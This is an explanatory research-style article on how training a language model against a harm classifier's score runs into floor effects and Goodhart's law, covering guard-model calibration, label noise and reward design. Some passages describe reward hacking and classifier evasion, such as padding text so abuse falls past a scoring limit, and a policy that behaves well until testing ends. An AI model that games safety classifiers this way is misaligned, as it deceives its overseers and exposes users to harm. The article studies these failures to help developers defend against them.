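# Floor effects and Goodhart's law when a language model is trained to minimise a harm score

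## Harm classifiers, scores with a floor, and Goodhart's law

A harm classifier is a model that estimates how likely a text, or a prompt together with a response, is to count as harmful. Its output, the harm score, is a number between 0 and 1, where lower means safer. Developers of language models use harm classifiers to filter training data, block responses before a user sees them, compare models, and provide a training signal. Training on the score makes it subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

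Suppose a developer has a chat model whose responses almost all score near zero already, and trains it to score lower still, so that the average falls from 0.008 to 0.004. If every score were an exact probability of harm, harmful responses would fall from eight in a thousand to four, which is worth having in a product with millions of users. But some of the remaining harm may be in responses that the classifier wrongly scores near zero, and lowering the average score gives no particular reason to expect fewer of those. The average can also halve because hundreds of harmless responses moved from 0.006 to 0.002, which makes nobody safer.

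### How a classifier arrives at a score

Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017, was for years the standard tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models and 29 that use it to filter training data. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. The API's main score is for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation.

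Several raters mark whether a comment is toxic, and the share who say yes becomes its label, so six raters out of ten give 0.6 (*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, 2023). Jigsaw then trains a network on millions of these comments, and the score is the network's prediction of the label for a new text. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that uses a single multilingual model and works on raw characters instead of words.

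A guard model is a language model that scores text by writing a one-word verdict. Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) receives a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the reply. It first writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if the text is unsafe, it lists the violated categories on a second line. Meta's red team, people whose job is to provoke harmful output, labelled about 14,000 prompts and responses, and Meta trained the model to write the matching word for each.

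Before a language model writes a word, it computes a raw number, a logit, for every word it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the logits of the two verdict words into a probability and ignore all other words:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$ are the two logits and $s$ is the harm score. Many systems never compute $s$. According to *ProbGuard* (2026), guardrails generally map a finished response to a discrete label, and a developer who wants a number has to compute it from the logits.

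Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen team, has three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. To apply the same formula, one has to decide whether the probability of "controversial" counts towards harm. The team's "strict" mode counts it and the "loose" mode doesn't. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a chat model on the verdict itself, with a reward of 1 if the guard labels both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise.

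All these scores estimate the probability that a text is harmful, or more exactly that an annotator would call it harmful, not how bad the harm would be. A crude insult that every rater would flag can score 0.95, while a calm paragraph with a lethal error in a drug dose may score 0.05 if few annotators would notice the error. Even Qwen3Guard's three "severity levels" partly reflect agreement, since the team defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whom one asks. Researchers disagree about whether the scores are good probabilities. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark for toxic output, treats the Perspective score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated it, but Hartmann and colleagues hold that the score does not match prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators.

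### What a floor does to a scale

In measurement theory, a floor effect occurs when a scale cannot distinguish between cases that cluster at its lower end. For example, if an exam is far too hard, nearly everyone gets zero, and the marks do not show who was close to passing and who had not studied at all.

Harm scores tend to bunch near the ends of their range. Liu and colleagues plotted the confidence of several guard models on a set of test prompts. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard (another open guard model), most predictions had a confidence between 90 and 100 per cent. For a text judged "safe", that means a harm score below 0.1. A chat model that mostly answers ordinary questions will have most of its responses in that range.

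Bunching alone is not a floor effect, because bunched scores can still differ in their later decimals. The formula above depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is the log-odds, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, and has no lower limit. A gap of −5 gives a score of 0.0067, and a gap of −10 gives 0.000045. The score therefore approaches 0 without reaching it, and two texts near the floor will usually have different scores. It is unclear whether that difference corresponds to any difference in harm.

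The labels give some grounds for that doubt. If 2 per cent of readers would find a comment toxic, ten raters will all judge it non-toxic about 82 per cent of the time, and it then gets the same label, zero, as a comment that would offend no one. Llama Guard's annotators chose between two labels, so their labels don't record which of two safe responses is safer. Such labels don't directly train a classifier to rank harmless texts, though it may still learn a useful ordering from the rest of its training data, where texts range from harmless to vile.

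### Pushing on the score

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. One can think of it as a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The reference model is the model that training starts from, and the developer compares the policy to it.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become:

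$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0 when the two models are identical. It is ln 100, or about 4.6, when the policy gives only responses from a group that makes up 1% of the reference model's output, and gives them in the same relative proportions as the reference model does.

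Best-of-n sampling needs no training. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the lowest harm score. A larger n optimises the score more strongly, much as more training steps do.

At the floor, either method can have too little signal to train on. The Qwen team drew eight responses to each training prompt and discarded every prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because a reward based on a safe/unsafe label provides no useful signal when all eight labels match. With a continuous score, eight safe responses would still differ by a few thousandths, which would provide a training signal, though not necessarily one that should be used.

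### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of Goodhart effect, in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The paper's notation treats high values as good, but low values are good on a harm score, so we select for those instead.

In **regressional** Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting on the proxy selects for both. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone: the players will be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. Similarly, sixteen equally harmless responses might have harm scores from 0.003 to 0.009 because of small differences in wording. Best-of-16 keeps the response that scored 0.003, and the whole improvement is error. Usually only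 part of the improvement is error. If goal and noise are both normally distributed and have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but in their simple model selection still helps on average, though less than the measure suggests.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation moves into unusual cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because someone fitted too simple a rule to ordinary data, or because the relationship itself is different in those cases. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design tolerance, so its readings predict damage well on ordinary days and badly in a hurricane. A harm classifier is similarly limited by the kinds of text in its training data. If training drives the policy towards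 very different text, such as long strings of vague reassurance in a mixture of languages, a score of 0.001 is an extrapolation. A milder version of this problem occurs even between ordinary chat models. Liu and colleagues found that the reliability of a guard's confidence varied with the model that had written the responses. Demski and Garrabrant find extremal Goodhart especially worrying because weak optimisation may give no sign of it.

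**Causal.** The proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity. A model that stopped mentioning gay people would lower such a score without removing any harm, and models can come to avoid whole topics this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of optimising a learned score too hard, treats the causal effect as a generalisation of the regressional one and expects the two to look alike in experiments.

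In the **adversarial** form of Goodhart's law, an agent with its own aims produces cases that the proxy misjudges. In a familiar but possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a forum user who learns that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text could write 501 characters of pleasantries and put the abuse after them. Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits this limit.

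It is less clear whether a policy in training can be such an agent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) leaves out the adversarial effect on the grounds that the models in its experiments were not powerful enough for it, but warns that later models might be. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a rich enough space is bound to find some candidates that behave adversarially. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be of much use, and points out that it is defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal effects are defined statistically.

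The complaint has some merit here. A policy with no aim beyond its training reward could find the 501-character limit by trial and error and write exactly what the forum user wrote. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, that would arguably be an extremal or a causal effect, since no agent with a different goal was involved. The text alone cannot show whether such an agent was involved, but the difference matters for predicting what the model will do next, because an agent with its own aims may behave well until the test is over.

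Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rough order in which the effects appear as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They have in mind a measure that can increase without limit, as do Manheim and Garrabrant, who let both goal and proxy take any real value. The wind gauge is the latter pair's only example of an instrument that runs out of range. A limit on the scale could matter a good deal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimisation is merely useless or does damage depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how often very large errors occur. A floor at zero restricts a score's errors in one direction. Which Goodhart effects does such a floor weaken, and which does it leave unchanged?

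## Finding out what a near-zero score can still tell you

Before training, a developer can check whether differences between near-zero scores are related to harm by having people label some of the model's lowest-scoring responses.

### Measuring the harm rate at each level

The developer first collects the starting model's responses to prompts like those it will receive in use, scores them, and plots the scores on a logarithmic scale. This scale gives each factor of ten the same space, so it spreads out the scores below 0.01 that an ordinary scale would squeeze into one bar. The developer then divides the low scores into bins, draws the same number of responses at random from each bin, and has people label them without seeing the scores. The labellers should apply the standard of harm that the developer cares about, which may differ from the one in the classifier's training data. Finally,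 the developer looks for the score below which the harm rate stops falling.

Suppose the labels come out like this (the figures are invented):

| Harm score | Responses labelled | Harmful | Harm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 2,000 | 60 | 3.0% | 2.3–3.9% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.2–0.8% |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,000 | 3 | 0.15% | 0.03–0.4% |
| below 0.0001 | 2,000 | 3 | 0.15% | 0.03–0.4% |

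The drop from 60 harmful responses to 8 is far too large to be chance. The drop from 8 to 3 might be chance, and below 0.001 there is no sign of a further fall. The scores in the lowest bin are also too low. If they were calibrated, 2,000 responses would contain 0.2 harmful ones on average, but the labellers found 3. I would be inclined to treat all scores below 0.001 as equal, since training on the differences would reward the policy for lower scores that don't reflect less harm.

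Rounding can also create a floor. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If a program computes the probability of "safe" in this format and subtracts it from 1, every harm score below about 0.002 comes out as exactly 0. It's safer to compute the score in 32-bit arithmetic from the difference between the two logits.

A harm rate that does fall from bin to bin can also mislead, because a guard model reads the prompt as well as the response. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single space. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses an average 62.9% probability of being safe when the prompt was safe, and 16.4% when it was unsafe. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard's share of "unsafe" verdicts was 42 percentage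 points higher with the unsafe prompt, and WildGuard's was 31 points higher. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for judging prompts and responses.

The lowest bins may therefore have a low harm rate only because they are full of responses to innocent prompts. A low rate that comes from the prompts is no help in training, because the policy can change its responses but not the prompts it receives. To check for this, the developer can sample several responses to each prompt and see whether the lower-scoring ones are harmful less often than the higher-scoring ones to the same prompt.

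### How many labels it takes

If a share $p$ of responses is harmful, a random sample of $n$ contains no harmful response with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the rule of three:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If labellers check 3,000 texts and find none harmful, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below about 0.1%. To show in the same way that texts scored 0.00001 are that safe, labellers would have to check 300,000 of them and find none harmful.

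Comparing two bins takes even more labels than the rule of three suggests. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.3% and 0.1% requires roughly 8,000 labels in each bin. With 1,000 in each, the expected counts are three and one, and the result will usually look flat even if the classifier can distinguish the two groups. A flat result from a small sample therefore doesn't show that the harm rates are the same.

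Labellers' mistakes can also produce a flat result. If they wrongly flag 0.15% of harmless responses, all the harm recorded in the two lowest rows of the table above could be false alarms. This is easy to check, because a second person only has to reread the few responses that the first one flagged. Harm that the labellers missed is harder to find, because it is among thousands of responses marked harmless, but a developer who knows how often labellers err can correct the measured rate.

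### What published calibration figures leave out

All this labelling is expensive, so it would be convenient to rely on published tests of the classifier instead. These usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

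Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A classifier that is always 99% confident and is right 85% of the time has an ECE of 14%.

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. Six could judge prompts, and all nine could judge responses. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, 11.4%. A guard's error could vary widely between benchmarks. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on the prompts of HarmBench, a benchmark of requests meant to elicit harmful output.

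Two papers from September 2026 cover newer guards. Lek and colleagues tested thirteen models on seven benchmarks. These included their own LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a language model can reconstruct a text when the text is assumed to be safe and when it is assumed to be unsafe. LLaDA-Guard came out best, but the comparison may favour it because Lek and colleagues built it. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared guards with general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items. When benchmarks that overlapped with a guard's training data were excluded, the four guards had an average error of 13%, against 20.5% for the general-purpose models.

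| Average ECE | Liu and colleagues, prompts | Liu and colleagues, responses | Lek and colleagues, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 22.7% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | – | – | 12.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% | 10.9% |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | – | – | 13.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard | – | – | 8.8% |

The columns use different test sets, so the smaller numbers on the right don't mean guards have improved. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are in all three columns, and their errors differ more between columns than the newer guards' errors do from each other.

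None of these averages isolates the near-zero band. Liu and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, and the top one holds every prediction with a confidence above 93.3%. That bin includes texts with harm scores of 0.05, 0.00001 and 0.99, because confidence is high at both ends of the scale. Their largest test set has 2,853 prompts, so by the rule of three it could not confirm a harm rate much below 0.1% even if every prompt had scored near zero. The test sets also contain a much larger share of harmful items than ordinary traffic. Hu, for example, chose about equal numbers of harmful and benign items.

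A low expected calibration error (ECE) would not show that differences between near-zero scores are meaningful. If 10,000 responses had scores spread between 0.00001 and 0.002, and the harm rate was 0.1% at every score, the ECE would be tiny because no score would be off by more than 0.001. Yet a higher score would not indicate a higher chance of harm.

Liu and colleagues' most quoted result shows a real calibration problem, but it isn't evidence that harmful prompts get scores near zero either. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers engineer to get past a model's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the guard flags.) With an F1 of 92.8%, at most about 13% of the verdicts can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error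 than the share of wrong verdicts. So if both figures describe the same predictions, more than 20 points of the error must come from cases where WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied.

Llama Guard 4 provides better evidence of confident mistakes. Lek and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between score and label, and the negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. For Llama Guard 4 the ECE and the Brier score are almost equal, at 12.7% and 12.65%, as they would be if the model were almost completely confident every time and wrong about one time in eight. Its negative log-likelihood is 1.69, against 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. If wrong verdicts account for nearly all of the 1.69, they contribute about 13 each, which corresponds to a probability of one or two in a million for the correct label. A harmful text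 misjudged this way would have a harm score of about 0.000002. This is a rough inference from averages, which don't separate missed harm from false alarms.

### Labels with mistakes in them

There are also reasons in the training of classifiers to doubt very low scores. One is that some of the labels are wrong. Suppose annotators flip a share $e$ of the labels at random, and a text's correct label is "harmful" with probability $p$. Its chance of carrying the label "harmful" is then

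$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest on average when the score equals $q$, the probability that the text is labelled harmful. For a completely harmless text, $p = 0$ and the best score is the label error rate, $e$. If 2% of labels are wrong, the best score is 0.02, or a log-odds of −3.9. Scores of 0.001 and 0.00001 are then both too low to be calibrated to the labels, since about 2% of the texts in any large harmless group will be labelled harmful.

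The *order* of the scores could still be right, because $q$ rises with $p$, but the labels help very little in learning it. With 2% noise, texts whose true probability of harm is 0.001 are labelled "harmful" 2.096% of the time, and texts whose true probability is 0.00001 are labelled "harmful" 2.001% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 350,000 labelled texts of each kind. The Qwen team trained the generative version of Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples, spread over many languages and both prompts and responses.

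The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a rough idea of how noisy real labels are. It reports that several Qwen models voted on the labels, and that the result had an F1 above 0.9 against a small set of human labels. If F1 were exactly 0.9 on a set that is half unsafe, with equally many mistakes in both directions, one label in ten would be wrong. The Qwen team then used Qwen3-32B to correct some of the remaining errors, so the final error rate is probably lower.

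Real labelling mistakes are not random, however. Hardly anyone would label a pancake recipe harmful, so $e$ may be far below the average error rate for obviously innocent text, and a very low score may be justified. The limit is more of a problem for responses near the subject of harm, such as a careful answer about medication, where annotators do make mistakes and developers most want a reliable score.

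The mix of training data also affects the scores and can make them too high. If half of the training texts are harmful but only one in 200 responses is harmful in use, Bayes' rule puts the correct log-odds 5.3 lower than the classifier's, provided that the harmful and harmless texts are otherwise of the same kinds. A score of 0.01 would then correspond to a harm rate of about 0.00005. The Qwen team observed this kind of effect when it trained its guard with twice the share of safe examples, and some borderline texts moved from unsafe to safe. (Elsewhere the team describes the opposite effect, which looks like a slip.) Such a shift changes every log-odds by the same amount, so the scores keep their order but not their accuracy as probabilities. This is another reason to rely on a measured harm rate instead of the classifier's score.

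### Log-odds that grow with training

Even if noisy labels make 0.02 the best score for harmless text, a classifier can produce scores of 0.00001, because a large network can fit its training labels almost perfectly, mistakes included. Data are called separable when some setting of the classifier's parameters puts every text labelled harmful on one side of a boundary and every other text on the other side. Once training has found such a setting, each doubling of all the log-odds lowers the cross-entropy further. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further from zero.

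Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast this happens for linear classifiers. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the weights are

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \ln t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is a fixed vector that defines the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, and the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The log-odds of a text with features $\mathbf{x}$ is the product $\mathbf{w}(t)\cdot\mathbf{x}$, or roughly $(\hat{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{x}) \ln t$. Its size depends on how far the text is from the boundary and on how long training has gone on.

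For the harmless training texts closest to the boundary, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\mathbf{x} = -1$. If we ignore the remainder, their score after $t$ steps is about $1/t$, which is 0.001 after 1,000 steps and 0.00001 after 100,000. This drop comes only from longer training, since the texts are exactly as harmless as before.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network to sort small images into ten classes. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the cross-entropy on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The cross-entropy rose because the network's predictions became more extreme on the images it still got wrong. In a harm classifier, the same process would push the scores for some of the missed harm even closer to zero.

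It is uncertain how far the theorem applies to guard models. The proof covers linear classifiers and a few restricted cases of deep networks. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about research methods in machine learning, Lyu and Li extended the theorem in 2020 to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, an optimiser whose variants are standard for language models, led to a different boundary in their example. Developers also often fine-tune for only a few passes over the data, so training may end long before the log-odds grow very large. I would treat the theorem as a reason to check any interpretation of the size of a log-odds, not as a prediction of that size.

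A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by a constant $T$ chosen to fit a labelled sample. For six general-purpose language models acting as moderators, Hu found that the best values of $T$ ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Those temperatures would raise a score of 0.000045 (a log-odds of −10) to between 0.024 and 0.25. But dividing by a positive constant never changes the order of the scores, so if the order below some level has nothing to do with harm, temperature scaling can improve calibration without making the order any more useful.

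Temperature scaling is less dependable for guard models, even for correcting the calibration of their scores. Liu and colleagues used a single benchmark to choose a temperature for each guard, then applied that temperature to the other benchmarks. The average calibration error on responses fell from 17.8% to 14.6% for one of HarmBench's guards, but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated.

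### Confidence far from the training data

Very low scores would be more reassuring if unfamiliar text reliably received a score near 0.5. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that networks built from ReLUs and linear layers, a common type, do almost the opposite. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. These networks divide their input space into a finite number of regions and compute a linear function in each. A straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the log-odds changes at a constant rate with distance, so unless that rate is zero, its magnitude grows without limit and the classifier approaches complete confidence far from any data it has seen.

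The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, a bounded range of inputs rules out arbitrarily high confidence. Text is bounded in this sense because a sentence is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be scaled up like a numerical input. Most language models also rescale their internal values at every layer, and many use units other than ReLUs. So the theorem itself doesn't carry over to guard models.

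But one reason for the problem does carry over. Ordinary training adjusts the log-odds on the training texts and includes no penalty for extreme scores on text unlike them. Scores on such text are a side effect of training and can differ greatly between guards. When Liu and colleagues gave the guards a prompt of a single space, the harm scores ranged from 0.005 for WildGuard to 0.71 for the stricter of two Aegis guards. It is reasonable to rate a blank prompt as safe, but a real prompt that scores 0.005 on WildGuard is then rated no safer than an empty one.

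A guard's reliability can depend on which chat model wrote the text. On responses to jailbreaks, WildGuard's calibration error was 9.2% when an early Qwen model had written the responses and 37.3% when a model called Koala had. Each group contained only about 60 responses, so part of the gap may be chance. Training also gradually makes a policy write differently from the model whose responses the developer labelled at the start. If the harm rate stopped falling at a score of 0.001 for the starting model, it may stop at 0.01 for the trained one, and the developer can only find out by labelling a fresh sample of the new responses.

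## Choosing how the score enters the training objective

If score differences below some floor carry no information about harm, training should ignore them. Whether it does depends on the reward, the function of the harm score that the training algorithm tries to increase. Some rewards are nearly flat close to zero, so optimisation almost stops there on its own. Others are at least as steep at 0.00001 as at 0.5, so optimisation continues below the floor.

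### Penalising the raw score

The simplest objective adds up two costs, the average harm score and the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$\min_{\pi}\; L\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[s(y)] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $L$ is the weight on harm and $b$ the weight on KL. To find the best policy for a given prompt, divide by $b$ and write $a = L/b$. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both costs fit into one average:

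$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + a\,s(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-a s(y)}}\right]$$

The last denominator is the reference model with each response reweighted by $e^{-as}$. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-a s(y)}}{Z}$$

The objective then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \ln Z$. $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is smallest (zero) when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

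Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses score 1 and the rest score very close to 0. At $a = 10$, the formula multiplies the probability of each harmful response by $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045, and leaves the others almost unchanged. The result is roughly the reference model with the harmful 1% removed. Its KL divergence from the reference model is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01. Raising $a$ to 100 changes very little, because the probability of a harmful response is already close to 0.

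With $a = 10$, lowering a near-zero score from 0.001 to 0.00001 raises a response's relative probability by a factor of $e^{10 \times 0.00099}$, or only about 1%. For a factor of 100, $a$ would have to be about 4,650. So the floor does stop the optimisation over a wide range of settings.

The rate of harm that the classifier misses also barely changes. If 0.1% of responses are harmful but score near zero, their share rises to 0.101%, because removing other responses increases the share of those that remain.

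Still, real settings of $a$ can be fairly high. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a KL weight of 0.005 with a reward between 0 and 1. With the harm score in place of their reward, that would make $a = 200$. A response scoring 0.00001 would then become 22% more likely relative to one scoring 0.001, and a response scoring 0.001 would become six times as likely relative to one scoring 0.01.

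Leaving out the KL penalty sets $b$ to 0 and $a$ to infinity. The best policy then always gives the lowest-scoring response available, for any reward that keeps rising as the score falls. The form of the reward affects only how quickly training reaches that policy.

### Taking the logarithm

Using $-\ln s$ as the reward exaggerates differences near zero, which look too small to train on in raw form. A drop from 0.001 to 0.00001 raises the reward by the same amount as a drop from 1 to 0.01. The reweighting factor becomes $s^{-a}$, so even at $a = 1$ the factor for a response scoring 0.00001 is 100 times that for one scoring 0.001.

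Suppose that 1% of the reference model's responses score 1, 98% score 0.001, and 1% score 0.00001. A penalty on the raw score with $a = 10$ raises the share of the lowest-scoring group from 1% to 1.02%. With $-\ln s$ and $a = 1$, that group grows to just over half of all responses, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 1.64 instead of 0.01. Both policies remove nearly all the responses that score 1. If the difference between 0.001 and 0.00001 does not reflect a difference in harm, the additional movement away from the reference model does not reduce harm.

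The reward $-\ln s$ can also favour harmful texts that the classifier misjudges. Judging from the calibration figures for Llama Guard 4, a harmful text that it confidently misjudges might score about 0.000002. At $a = 1$, the reward would multiply the probability of such a text, relative to that of a harmless answer scoring 0.001, by 500.

The logarithm of $1-s$ doesn't have this problem. Near zero, $\ln(1-s)$ is almost equal to $-s$, so it is just as flat there. At $a = 1$ it multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $1-s$, the classifier's probability that the response is safe. One could produce the same distribution without training by drawing a response from the reference model, accepting it with probability $1-s$, and drawing again after each rejection.

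The two logarithms are easy to confuse in code. For a guard model, $\ln(1-s)$ is the log-probability of the word "safe" and $\ln s$ is the log-probability of "unsafe". A reward of $\ln(1-s)$ levels off at the floor, but a reward of $-\ln s$ keeps rising as $s$ falls. A reward based on the log-odds doesn't level off either, because the log-odds is the difference between the two logarithms.

| Reward | Gain when the score falls from 0.9 to 0.001 | Gain when it falls from 0.001 to 0.00001 |
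|---|---|---|
| $-s$ | 0.90 | 0.00099 |
| $\ln(1-s)$ | 2.30 | 0.00099 |
| $-\ln s$ | 6.80 | 4.61 |
| $\ln((1-s)/s)$, the negative log-odds | 9.10 | 4.61 |
| 1 for a "safe" verdict, 0 for "unsafe" | 1 | 0 |

### Rewards without an upper limit

The third and fourth rewards in the table can grow without limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how well a KL penalty limits the effect of errors in such rewards. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is error. The penalty's effect depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, and light-tailed otherwise.

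Kwa and colleagues prove that, for heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy gives slightly more probability to extremely high rewards. Suppose that the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the reference model. Raising that probability to $10/t$ adds about 10 or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.15 when $t = 1{,}000$ and about 0.0003 when $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The policy still behaves like the reference model in nearly every case, so if true value is light-tailed, the average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

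With light tails this can't happen. A limit on the KL divergence also limits the gain in average reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value and error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes average true value grow without limit. This theorem is of little use for harm, because a harmless response already has the highest possible value.

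A harm score between 0 and 1 rules out the catastrophic case, because no rare response can receive an enormous reward. If the average score is 0.008, no policy can lower it by more than 0.008, and shifting a millionth of the probability can lower it by at most a millionth. Milder failures are still possible. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, true reward eventually fell as optimisation continued. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they examined, so they suspect that such declines come from errors that depend on true value, a case their positive theorem doesn't cover.

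"Catastrophic Goodhart" examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and the rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. The paper also describes an automated search for strings with very high rewards. The best string was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but raise its average reward by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring about reward models of this kind, but the log-odds of a guard model may have different tails.

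Even light tails may not be enough for $-\ln s$. Suppose the lowest scores are evenly spread, so that one response in 100,000 scores below 0.00001 and one in a million scores below 0.000001. The tail of $-\ln s$ is then exponential, which counts as light, but at $a = 1$ the total weight $Z$ is infinite. No best policy exists, because moving to lower scores can always improve the objective despite the larger KL penalty. In practice the number of possible responses is finite, which limits the reward, but the lowest possible score may be far below any that the developer has checked against labels.

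It also matters whether the limit applies to each response or only to their average. Kwa and colleagues warn against maximising a bounded function of the *average* reward, minus a KL penalty, when errors are heavy-tailed. Once the average is high, raising it further barely improves the objective, so the model does best by keeping the KL divergence near zero and getting the high average from a few extreme responses. Almost all its other responses are then no better than the reference model's.

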